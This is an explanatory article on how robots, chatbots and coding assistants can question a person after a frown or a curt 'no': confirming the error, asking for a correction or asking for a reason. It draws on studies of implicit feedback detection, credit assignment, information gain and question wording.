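# How an agent should question a person after a negative reaction: confirming the error, asking for the right action, or asking for the reason

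## The three questions an agent can ask after a negative reaction

Interactive agents, such as household robots, chatbots and coding assistants, act for a person and adapt to that person's responses. People often react to an agent's mistakes with only a frown, a sigh or a curt "no". Such a reaction is a sign that something may have gone wrong, but it is poor evidence of what. An agent that can speak or write can ask whether its last action was wrong, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. The three questions differ in what the agent learns and in how much work they make for the person.

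Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee across a cluttered table to someone working there. It takes the shortest route, which runs over an open laptop. The robot keeps the mug level and hits nothing, but the person frowns as the mug passes over the keyboard.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a very similar scene and explain how a competent robot gets into it. In their version, a person taught the robot by demonstration, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the distance to the laptop varied between runs. From those runs alone, the robot cannot tell whether that distance is unimportant or the person just never paid attention to it.

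### What a frown leaves open

The person may be frowning about something unrelated to the robot, such as an unwelcome email. A detected reaction that isn't about the agent's action is a false alarm, and a robot that learns from one will give up a good route.

If the frown was about the robot, the person may have objected to its speed, the height of the mug, how near it came to their face, or the robot carrying it over the laptop. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which action, or which part of it, a reaction refers to. After finding the faulty part, the robot would still have to choose a better action, such as going round the laptop, waiting until the person closes the lid, or setting the mug down at the near edge of the table.

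The frown also reflects a more general preference, which would determine what the agent should do in other cases. If the person wants liquids kept away from electronics, the agent may carry a plate of toast over the laptop but should not carry a glass of water over a phone. If the person dislikes anything moving in front of the screen, the toast is as bad as the coffee, but the agent may carry the water over the phone.

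Robot learning has standard terms for these things. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. A reward function is the agent's numerical model of what the person wants: it gives each situation a score, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest total. The score depends on features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as speed, tilt or distance to the laptop. Merker and colleagues use a simple weighted sum:

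R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Here s is the situation, each φ is the value of one feature, and each θ is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. If a robot's weight for laptop distance is zero, it will pass over the laptop whenever that is the shortest route, and the route will have no fault under its own scoring.

The frown is implicit feedback, which is information the agent infers from behaviour that the person did not intend as teaching. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people frown and gesture anyway, so learning from these reactions adds no work for them. They also expect implicit feedback to carry less information than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret, since people can smile even when they are frustrated.

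Explicit feedback is information a person gives deliberately, for instance by answering a question. Asking also lets the agent choose what the feedback is about, an advantage that *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes in its formal account of feedback. If a person reacts unprompted, the agent has to guess what they are reacting to.

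Papers disagree about what counts as implicit feedback. Metz and colleagues include ordinary language, because a program must interpret it before turning it into a score. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applies the term to follow-up messages in a chat, such as a request to label the axis of a plot. For an agent deciding whether to ask a question, it is more useful to classify feedback by whether the person meant to give it. By that test, a typed complaint is explicit even when it is no more specific than a frown.

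### What each question addresses

The confirmation question, "Was what I just did wrong?", takes a yes or no answer and settles whether the frown was about the action. If the answer is no, the robot keeps its route and its reward function. If the answer is yes, the robot has a reason to change but doesn't learn what to do instead. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, point out that a negative verdict applies to the whole motion, even though only part of it may have caused the failure. A "yes" therefore also counts against keeping the mug level, which the robot did throughout.

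The correction question is "What should I have done instead?" The answer is an action, a demonstration or, for an agent that writes, a rewritten output. For example, the person might take hold of the robot's arm and lead it around the far side of the laptop. This immediately gives the robot a better action to use with the next mug, but only indirect evidence about what was wrong and what the person prefers in general. The new path keeps clear of the laptop, but it is also longer, lower and farther from the person's face, and any of these differences could be what mattered. Corrections on other tables, with the objects in other places, would narrow down the possibilities.

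The reason question is "Why was that wrong?" The person answers by naming what they objected to in the action, such as "It was right over my laptop." From this, the robot can start to learn the person's general preference, since there will be laptops on other tables. But the person has not said how much clearance is enough, or whether an empty mug would have been fine. The robot must also find the new route itself, which is easy for an arm that can plan paths, but the answer doesn't help an agent without that skill.

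So a correction bears most directly on the policy, and a reason on the reward function. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) similarly divides language into instructions, which express specific goals, and descriptions, which give abstract information about preferences or the world.

An agent that asks the correction question or the reason question assumes that its action was wrong. If the person was frowning at an email, "Why was that wrong?" would puzzle them, and a polite person may invent a fault just to have an answer. The agent can avoid this assumption by asking the confirmation question.

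### The same problem in text

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to speed up a slow web page. The assistant installs a caching library and changes three files, and the developer replies "no, not like that". The assistant hardly needs to ask whether it made an error, because the reply is plainly about its work. But the developer could be objecting to the new library, the number of changed files, or caching itself. If the assistant asks what to do instead, the developer might paste in a shorter database query, which fixes this page. If it asks why, the developer might answer that the project accepts no new libraries. That rule also applies to later tasks, but the assistant still has to find another way to speed up the page.

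Users often object to a coding agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. It classifies a reply as a rejection when the user refuses or reverts the work without giving a specific correction, and it counts corrections and reports of broken code separately. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back in one of these ways after about 46% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. A language model labeled the pushback, and in a test on 100 messages it matched the human verdict on whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time. The 46% is therefore approximate, but errors on that scale would not bring it close to 3%.

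Users often don't elaborate on a negative reaction, even if the agent waits. *Feedback by Design* (2026) asked people what they do after an unsatisfactory chatbot answer, and they said they often first rephrase or repeat the request and rarely put effort into detailed feedback.

An agent that can ask questions may still ask them poorly. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, reports a preliminary test on ten research tasks with an agent built on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025. Even with a tool for questioning the user, the agent tended to make assumptions where it should have asked. When told to ask before every action, it mostly asked the user to evaluate its work, sometimes to choose among options, and rarely to provide a correction. Stronger models may do better, but the test suggests that telling an agent to ask more often does not by itself produce a good mix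 of questions.

### Burden and bits

Every question imposes some user burden, which is the time, mental effort, physical effort and annoyance it causes. Leading a robot arm around a laptop takes more effort than saying yes. In an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, people took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to judge a motion the robot had just made.

An agent can weigh the burden of a question against the information in the answer, which researchers measure in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, as with a coin toss. An answer that picks out one of four equally likely possibilities carries two bits. A "yes" that the agent was already almost sure of carries very little information.

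The information gain of a question is the drop in uncertainty that the agent can expect from the answer. Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, define it for the best question of a given type. For any single question it comes to

IG = H(ω) − E[H(ω | c)]

where ω is whatever the agent is unsure of, such as the weights in its reward function, and c is the person's answer. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and E is an average over the answers the person might give. A plain yes or no can never yield more than one bit on average. Corrections and reasons have no such ceiling, because the person chooses from many possible answers.

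### What researchers call these questions

Much of the research divides teaching along lines similar to confirmation, correction and reason, though little of it uses those words. Cakmak and Thomaz sort a robot's questions into three types. In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show the skill. In a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) simulates agents that learn to avoid side effects such as broken vases. These agents can request approval of an action, a correction, or an annotated version of either. Metz and colleagues classify feedback by the person's intent, and *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) makes a similar division for spoken or written comments.

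| Source | Close to confirmation | Close to correction | Close to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Thomaz | label query | demonstration query | feature query |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | approval | correction | annotated approval, annotated correction |
| Metz and colleagues | evaluate | instruct | describe |
| *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* | evaluative | imperative | descriptive |

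The scheme of Metz and colleagues fits the three questions best. In their example of a household robot, the owner can say that the cleaning was bad, tell the robot to use a different cleaner, or explain that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special one. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, lists evaluative and corrective feedback but has no separate category for reasons. It groups critiques, instructions and demonstrations under "guidance".

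Some of the matches in the table are only approximate. A robot makes label and demonstration queries because it is uncertain. In a label query, it performs a motion to have the person judge it, and in a demonstration query, it picks a new starting position. After a frown, the robot has already performed the motion, and the correction question is about the situation that went wrong.

Annotated feedback is the weakest match because the annotations Anand and Saisubramanian use give the severity of the harm but not its cause. An agent can still infer something like a reason from many such labels. In their simulation, a broken vase is a mild harm on carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. A classifier trained on enough answers can learn that the severity depends on the floor, which a person could have explained in one sentence.

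Feature queries come closer to reason questions, but they usually name a feature and ask about it. Cakmak and Thomaz list four forms: does this feature matter, must it have this value, may it have this value, and what values can it take? Only the last is open-ended, and it still names the feature. A person can quickly answer "Was it because I passed over the laptop?", but the robot can ask this only if it has already identified the laptop as a possible reason. "Why was that wrong?" lets the person give a reason the robot had never considered, such as that the mug is an heirloom and should not leave the shelf.

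The robot then has to interpret the answer. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) presents a method that learns from people's descriptions of the features behind their preferences. The method assumes that the system can match each description to the right feature in its own representation, and the paper acknowledges that ambiguous wording makes this hard in practice.

An agent can also mix the forms. The robot that Merker and colleagues built names a feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then requests new demonstrations, so the person answers a question about a feature by moving the arm.

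## Detecting a negative reaction and working out what it refers to

Before an agent can ask about a negative reaction, it has to notice the reaction and connect it to something it did. Both steps are unreliable. Detectors miss many errors that people notice, they respond to frowns and smiles that have other causes, and a real reaction can come seconds after the action that provoked it. Which question the agent should ask depends largely on how far it can trust the detection.

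### From a recording to a suspicion

A robot usually detects negative reactions from video. Software measures how strongly the muscles in each part of the face are contracting. Researchers call these measurements action units; a lowered brow, for example, is action unit 4. The software may also track gaze and head movements, and a microphone can add the person's tone of voice and words. A classifier trained on labelled recordings converts a few seconds of these measurements into a score, and the agent suspects an error when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. An agent that works through text has only the messages, and often uses a language model as the classifier.

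*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a complete system for a robot arm that helps people assemble a bench and pack boxes. Several times a second, a classifier labels whether the person's face looks like a reaction to an error. If more than half of the labels in a four-second window are positive, the system checks whether the arm was moving at the time or had moved in the previous three seconds. If not, the system ignores the reaction because there was no recent action to object to. Otherwise, the arm pauses and the robot asks a yes-or-no question about how the task is going. If the person answers that nothing is wrong, the system becomes less sensitive to reactions for a while.

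When the person speaks, a language model classifies the remark. If it plainly reports an error, as in "You made a mistake", the agent goes straight to an apology and a recovery routine. If it might not be about an error, as in "you missed it", the agent asks the yes-or-no question.

In an experiment with 28 people, half worked with this robot, which watched their faces, and half with one that waited for spoken error reports. The first robot detected errors sooner, and people rated it a better teammate. It checked each suspected error with the person before acting on it, so the result is evidence for combining a detector with a question, but doesn't show that a robot could safely act on the detector alone.

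### Matching a reaction to an action

Suppose the robot carrying the coffee detects a frown. It has been lowering the mug to the table for the past second, and for the two seconds before that it was carrying the mug over the laptop. If it attributes the frown to what it was doing when the frown appeared, it will change how it lowers mugs and keep carrying them over laptops.

TAMER, a method for training agents through a person's button presses, attributes feedback to several recent actions. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) uses it with voice feedback. The agent uses a probability distribution over reaction delays to estimate how likely it is that the person was reacting to each recent action. It then multiplies the feedback by that probability before learning from it.

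Suppose a person frowns at the coffee robot 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the cause, with every delay in that range equally likely. The arm was crossing the laptop for three quarters of the time in which the cause could have occurred, and lowering the mug for the remaining quarter. A feedback value of −1 therefore becomes −0.75 for the crossing and −0.25 for the lowering. The lowering gets some blame even if nothing was wrong with it, and the robot would need more reactions to find that out.

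The result depends on the assumed distribution of delays. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the choice of distribution as largely unexplored and notes that many systems treat all delays up to the average human reaction time as equally likely. Real delays vary with how hard the person is concentrating and how complicated the scene is. In the experiments of *DQN-TAMER* (2018), human feedback could harm an agent's learning when the agent treated it as immediate. A method that allowed for delay still worked when the real delays followed a different distribution from the assumed one, so a rough estimate of the delay is much better than ignoring it.

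Reactions can also begin before the event they refer to. In recordings of people watching a simulated taxi, Cui and colleagues found that reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event, such as a crash, and 3.6 seconds after it. Someone who sees the arm heading for the laptop may frown before the mug gets there. A method that links reactions only to earlier actions would then attribute the frown to the start of the movement, when the robot was lifting the mug.

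When an agent can't tell which action a reaction refers to, it can link the reaction to a larger piece of behaviour. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance that moves one limb at a time. The researchers could not reliably tell when a person had noticed a mistake, because some people reacted late and others let mistakes pass. They therefore treated everything a person did during one limb's sequence as a response to the whole sequence. This method can show that something went wrong with the left arm, but not which movement was wrong. That is often enough for the robot to ask a question, since the person's answer can supply the detail.

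### How much a face reveals

EMPATHIC, a framework Cui and colleagues published in 2020, was an early attempt to learn a task from people who had not been told to teach or even to react. The researchers paid 17 people according to how well a simulated taxi performed. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers often made it choose bad targets. Participants knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions.

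The researchers trained a neural network on these recordings to predict which of the three events had just happened, using only the person's face and head movements. They combined its predictions over an episode to rank the three objects from best to worst. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order, and 0 on average for guessing.

Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching each person's face beside a disguised version of the game. Their average scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.21, and only one of the six did clearly better than chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings not used to train it. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi chose its next moves based on their facial reactions, and in nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi moving at random.

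The network's predictions also carried over to a robot arm sorting cans. Averaging its scores over all the viewers produced a ranking of eight arm movements with a τ of 0.70. But a household robot usually has only one person's face to read, and that person is often looking at something else. The participants in this experiment sat in a quiet room, had money at stake, and had no task other than watching.

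Conversation is a harder case. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), Janssens, De Bock and colleagues recorded 40 people in 240 scripted conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant comment. After replying to each utterance, people pressed a button to say whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. They labelled about 2,600 short exchanges this way, 27% of them as mistakes. Earlier studies had mostly relied on outside observers, or had assumed that people noticed every planned error.

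The classifiers received only the moments with the most facial movement, as silent video cropped to the person's face. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable exchange. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best classifier reached 0.48. The same design reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused or neutral, so it could recognise confusion when people displayed it openly.

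Seventeen human observers then judged whether 20 of the exchanges contained a mistake. They watched the whole clips, uncropped but still silent, and were right 56% of the time. Only 6 of the 20 clips contained a mistake, so always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70%. The best score any observer got was also 70%. The observers agreed with each other no more than expected by chance.

Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The experiment may exaggerate this, because the participants had a button for reporting mistakes and nothing depended on the robot getting the recipe right. The observers also did not have the participants' words or tone of voice, which a robot in a real conversation would have.

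Adding sound does not solve the problem, though. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect errors in nearly 16 hours of conversation with a social robot or a voice assistant. The organisers' own detector used face, head movement, voice and transcribed speech. It caught 39.5% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 test sessions, or about eight per session. The two teams that submitted detectors did better, but the organisers report that users did not react to every error, which limits any detector that relies on reactions.

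The next round, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used raw webcam video of people watching clips of robots and humans, most of which showed a failure. The organisers' detector mostly predicted "failure" regardless of the viewer's expression, and its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to failures and ordinary clips, was 50.4%. All three teams beat the organisers' detectors in at least one part of the competition.

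### People who show little, and people who laugh

A single threshold for detecting a negative reaction does not suit everyone. In the dance experiment by Hayes and colleagues, coders counted an average of about 32 visible responses per person. The most expressive person produced more than 77. Three of the 11 people produced 12 or fewer, even though they could say afterwards that the robot had made mistakes. One participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, then told the robot it had done the dance correctly.

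People may also react less as they get used to a robot. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two datasets that pair people's reactions with their deliberate ratings of a robot. In one, 72 people played six rounds of the video game *Space Invaders* with a robot partner and rated it through the keyboard. In some rounds, the robot's spaceship crossed to the person's side of the screen to help. People's faces moved more during these visits in rounds three and four than in rounds five and six. But the later visits came at a different point in the game, after the robot had cleared its own side, so familiarity may not be the only cause.

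The second dataset covers 40 people who posed for a robot photographer that told jokes and gave instructions between shots. Their expressiveness fell slightly over the session but rose during the build-up to each photo. So a small frown in the tenth week might mean as much as a large one on the first day. A detector that learns how expressive each person normally is, and keeps updating that baseline, would be more likely to notice the small frown.

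Smiles are hard to interpret because people also smile at errors. In the taxi recordings, Cui and colleagues found no strong link between smiles and either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated a smile as praise. In the dance experiment, people smiled about twice as often per sequence when the robot made a mistake. Hayes and colleagues suggest that some people found the first mistake funny and stopped smiling when the mistakes continued.

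People also laughed often around a coffee-making robot in *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which was placed in a university hallway for three weeks. They laughed at 35% of its 43 errors, and in 33% of the 39 visits they laughed at some point outside the errors. These percentages aren't directly comparable because one counts errors and the other counts visits. Visits lasted more than five minutes on average, so laughter could still be more concentrated around errors. But a robot that treated every laugh as a complaint would raise many false alarms, and treating laughter as approval instead would teach it to repeat some of its errors. People were also reacting to their friends and their phones, especially when they came in groups.

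Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, advise robot designers to treat an expression as something that correlates with failure, without assuming that it reveals what the person feels, since a person may squint because of the light. A detector can learn that a laugh with lowered eyebrows often accompanies errors in a given setting, and the robot can let the person explain the cause.

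### Dissatisfaction in chats

Negative reactions can be hard to detect even in text, because users often respond to a poor answer by typing the next request without commenting on it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well classifiers can detect dissatisfaction that users reported themselves, using 824 messages from conversations with ChatGPT. Of these messages, 17.8% followed an answer that the user had marked as dissatisfying.

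The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Guessing would score 17.8%. The best classifier, a small language model trained on part of the data, scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1, a much larger model given instructions but not trained on the data, scored about 26%. Newer models may do better, but they can't recover a complaint that the user left out.

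Context improved detection in some cases and worsened it in others. The message "SHORTER" was easier to recognise as dissatisfaction when the classifier could compare it with the user's previous request. But GPT-5.1 did worse when it was also given the chatbot's answer. It sometimes mistook an ordinary change of topic for displeasure, for instance when a user followed an explanation of a search function with a line of code.

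Learning from a complaint is still difficult after an agent has detected it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rewrite chatbot answers that had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one version using only the original request and another using the user's complaint as well. The researchers then trained two small language models on each set of rewrites.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, the version that used the complaints did better in three of four comparisons and almost the same in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it did worse in all four, and in the worst case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

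A complaint like "shorter" is good evidence of what one user wanted from one answer, but weak evidence of what other users want or what the same user will want tomorrow. An agent that asks for the reason can find out whether the user always prefers short answers or just had a character limit to meet.

### From a detection to a probability

The agent needs to turn an uncertain detection into a probability that it made an error. It can do this with Bayes' rule, which combines how often the agent makes errors with how often the detector registers a negative reaction after errors and after acceptable actions.

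Suppose that 20% of a robot's actions are wrong. Its detector fires after 75% of the wrong actions and after 12.5% of the acceptable ones. Then

P(wrong | detected) = (0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125) = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6

In 100 actions, the detector fires 25 times, 15 times after a wrong action and 10 times after an acceptable one. If the robot asked "What should I have done instead?" after every detection, it would ask the person to correct an acceptable action 10 times out of 25. It is better to ask first whether the action was wrong, because the person can dismiss a false alarm with one word. The probability that the action was wrong after a detection is 0.6, so the answer also provides nearly one bit of information.

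The detector also misses 5 of the 20 wrong actions. After an action with no detected reaction, the chance of an error is 5 in 75, or about 7%, so silence is reasonable evidence that the action was acceptable. Silence is weaker evidence when a person shows little reaction. If the detector caught only a quarter of that person's objections, with the same rate of false alarms, the chance of an error after silence would be about 18%, just below the robot's starting estimate of 20%.

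The probability that a detected reaction reflects a real error depends as much on how often the robot errs as on how accurate the detector is. If the same robot improves until only 5% of its actions are wrong, a detection reflects a real error 24% of the time. As a robot improves, it will therefore overestimate the chance that a frown signals an error unless it updates its assumed error rate.

The detector in this example is also better than many real signals, since it is six times as likely to fire after a wrong action as after an acceptable one. In the dance experiment, people frowned about two and a half times as often during a sequence they considered wrong as during a correct one. With that ratio, a robot's detection of a frown would raise the chance of an error from 20% to about 38%, so the frown would probably be a false alarm.

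A clear verbal "no" is far stronger evidence of an error. Suppose people say "no, not like that" after 40% of wrong actions and 0.5% of acceptable ones. The chance of an error is then about 95%, and asking "Was that wrong?" would mostly annoy the person, because they have already said it was. The agent should instead ask what it should have done or why the action was wrong.

The agent may still have to work out which action the person meant. The coding assistant in the earlier example can reduce this doubt by stopping work as soon as the developer says "no" and naming the change it is asking about.

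## Asking whether the last action was wrong

An agent that suspects an error can check with the person before changing anything. The coffee robot stops, says "I just took the mug over your laptop. Was that wrong?", and waits for a yes or no. It needs to name the action because it may already be doing something else, such as lowering the mug, and the person may answer about that instead. If a movement is hard to put into words, the robot can replay it with an empty gripper or show a short video of it.

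### What the agent does with the answer

If the person says "No, it was fine", the robot keeps its route. It can also label the recording of the frown "not an error" and use it to train the reaction detector. With enough of these examples, the detector can learn to recognize when this person is frowning at something else, such as an unwelcome email. Cakmak and Thomaz add that a robot can treat an approved motion as another demonstration of the task. But the answer applies only to the action the robot named, and the person may have been frowning about something the robot did earlier.

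If the person says "Yes, it was wrong", the robot lowers the value of that action and will choose it less often, but it still doesn't know what to do instead. Suppose the robot knows four ways to deliver the mug, exactly one of them is acceptable, and it has no idea which. The person's answers are right nine times out of ten. If the person approves the route over the laptop, the probability that this route is acceptable rises from 25% to 75%. If the person rejects it, that probability drops to about 4%, but the probability for each of the other three rises only to 32%. Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, make the general point that approval is usually more informative than disapproval, because most situations offer more bad actions than good ones.

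A robot that learns by imitation has particular difficulty using a rejection, because most such methods are designed for good examples only. Cakmak and Thomaz describe two ways to use a bad example. The robot can adjust its model to make the rejected motion less likely, or use the rejection to direct its next questions towards motions that are more likely to be right.

### One answer about a long action

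If the robot asks whether the whole delivery was wrong and the person says yes, that answer covers the lifting and the setting down as well as the crossing. The person may also say the delivery was fine because most of it was.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out how much this hurts learning. In their model, the agent acts for H steps, divided into m segments of equal length, and receives a thumbs up or thumbs down after each segment. The chance of a thumbs up depends on x, the total reward in the segment:

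P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a good step is worth 0.5 and a bad step −0.5. Ten good steps get a thumbs up 99.3% of the time. If one of the ten is bad, the figure is still 98.2%, so the agent can rarely detect the bad step from the answer. If the agent asks about a single step, a good one gets a thumbs up 62% of the time and a bad one 38%, a difference the agent can learn from.

Du and colleagues measured learning by regret, the total reward the agent loses by not acting as well as possible. Their upper limit on regret contains the factor exp(H·r/2m), where H is the number of steps, r is the largest reward a single step can have, and m is the number of segments. In their simulations, which used 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion with one segment, 12 with ten segments and 1.3 with a hundred. These are worst-case figures, but Du and colleagues also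 proved that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size, and regret fell steeply in their simulations as the number of segments grew.

When the agent received a numerical total for each segment instead of a thumbs up or down, the number of segments made almost no difference. Shorter segments help mainly because a thumbs up or down conveys so little information. But the model includes no penalty for asking, even though a hundred segments require a hundred questions.

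It also leaves open where one step should end and the next begin. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the result to problems with very many possible situations and got the best guarantee from segments of equal length. But their simulated feedback is equally reliable wherever a segment starts and stops, whereas a person can more easily judge "when I lifted the mug" than "between the second and fourth seconds". *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides a screen-operating agent's work into subgoals, using the intentions the agent wrote down while working. An agent could use the same divisions when questioning a person about its work.

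Cakmak and Thomaz propose partial label queries, in which the robot performs a small part of a skill and asks whether it is right so far before continuing. The idea came from their experiment, where people learning tasks sometimes asked whether a single step was correct. These queries suit training sessions better than everyday use, where few people would want a robot to keep stopping to ask questions while it brings them coffee. After a frown, the robot can instead ask about the steps it has already finished. If exactly one of eight steps was wrong, the robot can find it with three questions by asking each time about half of the steps that could still be the wrong one. Asking about the steps one by one could take seven questions.

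The agent could also ask when things started to go wrong. *SEAgent* (2025), a system for training agents that operate computers, uses an automatic judge to find the first wrong step in a failed attempt, then labels all the earlier steps as good and only that step as bad. A person who says "it was fine until you reached the laptop" gives the agent the same labels in one answer.

For coding assistants, an obvious unit is everything the assistant does between two user messages, which is how *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) divides conversations. That can still be a lot of work, and later work may overwrite parts of it. The assistant that installed a caching library and changed three files would learn more by asking only about the library.

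### Letting the person mark the bad part

Cui and Niekum's method, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), lets the person divide the action into good and bad parts. The robot shows a path, and the person marks the points where it turns from good to bad or back again. Every step between two marks gets the same label, so a few marks can label a long path.

ARC uses these labels to test possible reward functions. For a reward function R, it calculates how likely the person would be to label action a in situation s as good or bad:

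P(good | R) = e^(αQ(s,a)) / Z

P(bad | R) = 1 − P(good | R)

Q(s,a) is the total reward, according to R, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. Z makes the probabilities of all the actions in that situation add up to one, and α is how much the agent trusts the labels. A reward function that gives no weight to laptop distance favours the short route and so predicts a "good" label for it. When the person marks the crossing as bad, that reward function becomes less plausible. The "good" labels for the lifting and lowering keep the agent from blaming those parts of the delivery.

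Cui and Niekum tested ARC on 8-by-8 grids with randomly generated rewards. A program that knew the true rewards stood in for the person. On paths of eight steps, ARC needed only two marks on average to label all eight. An earlier method, which asked for the right action in the eight situations where it was least certain, learned more per round at first, but ARC had almost caught up after 12 rounds. When Cui and Niekum counted each mark and each demonstrated action as one unit of effort, ARC learned faster. In a second task, placing an object on a table in relation to two others, ARC was ahead after the fifth round even when the methods were compared round by round.

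Real people may not find giving a mark and demonstrating an action equally easy, and they have to watch the path before they can mark it. They also make mistakes. When Cui and Niekum tested ARC with up to 40% of the labels wrong, it learned less well, though lowering α helped.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that ARC learned more from each query than the paper's own method but took much longer to run. Much of ARC's computation goes into choosing an informative path to show. An agent responding to a negative reaction can skip that search because it already knows which path to ask about.

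Marking a finished path requires a screen or some other way to display it. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving the teacher a gamepad to use while the robot moves. Each attempt starts with the label "good". When the robot makes an error that is hard to fix, the teacher presses a button, and every step counts as bad until the teacher presses it again. The robot leaves the bad steps out of its training, whereas ARC uses them as evidence against reward functions. For small errors, the teacher can steer the robot directly. With both kinds of feedback, a physical robot learned manipulation tasks in less than an hour.

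People press the button late, so the first moments of an error keep the label "good", a problem that a replay avoids. The button also requires the teacher to watch the robot throughout. Marking errors in text or code is much simpler, because the person can select the wrong sentence or lines.

### Neutral, leading and implicit questions

The wording of a question can reveal which answer the agent expects. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment with human learners, 81% of the questions took a yes or no answer. Most were neutral, such as "Can I use other colors?" A few were statements with a tag, such as "I can use either hand, right?", which a participant said after already starting to move the other hand. The tag shows that the speaker expects a "yes". A robot that says "That was wrong, right?" may therefore get agreement from someone who had no objection.

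How often this would happen is uncertain, because people seem to resist suggestions from robots better than suggestions from other people. The news article *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers asked witnesses about objects that had not been in a scene. The witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate when a human asked these misleading questions, but the same questions had no effect when a small robot asked them. Children may be more suggestible. Susanne Bard reports on a study in which robots sometimes suggested wrong answers to very easy questions. Adults were not swayed, but 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' suggestions. Both experiments were about facts, and a person's opinion of a robot's behaviour may be easier to sway. A neutral question is the safer choice, since it takes the agent no more effort to ask.

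An agent can also confirm without asking a separate question. Researchers who study spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone timetable services, distinguish explicit from implicit confirmation. After hearing a request for a train to the Dutch town of Swalmen, a system can confirm explicitly by asking "Do you want to go to Swalmen?", or implicitly by asking "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" Similarly, the coffee robot could say "I'll keep drinks away from your laptop. Where would you like this one?" This saves the person a question if the assumption is right, but if it is wrong, they have to ignore the new question and correct the assumption.

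Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, measured that extra work in 443 exchanges between 20 people and two Dutch train timetable systems. After a misunderstanding, people replied with an average of 3.4 words when the system asked explicitly for confirmation and 7.1 when it confirmed implicitly.

An agent also shouldn't rely on hearing the word "no" to detect an error. When an explicit question contained an error, only 57% of replies included a "no". Another 6% included a "yes", and 37% had neither. For example, the person might just name the right station. When the system had understood correctly, 93% of replies included a "yes". Treating every reply without a "yes" as a sign of an error would have caught 94% of the errors, and 88% of the flagged replies would have been responses to real errors.

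Asking "Was that wrong?" is risky with a curt speaker, because a person who snaps "No!" may mean that the action was fine or may still be complaining about it. "Was that all right?" is safer because the agent can treat anything other than a clear "yes" as a probable objection.

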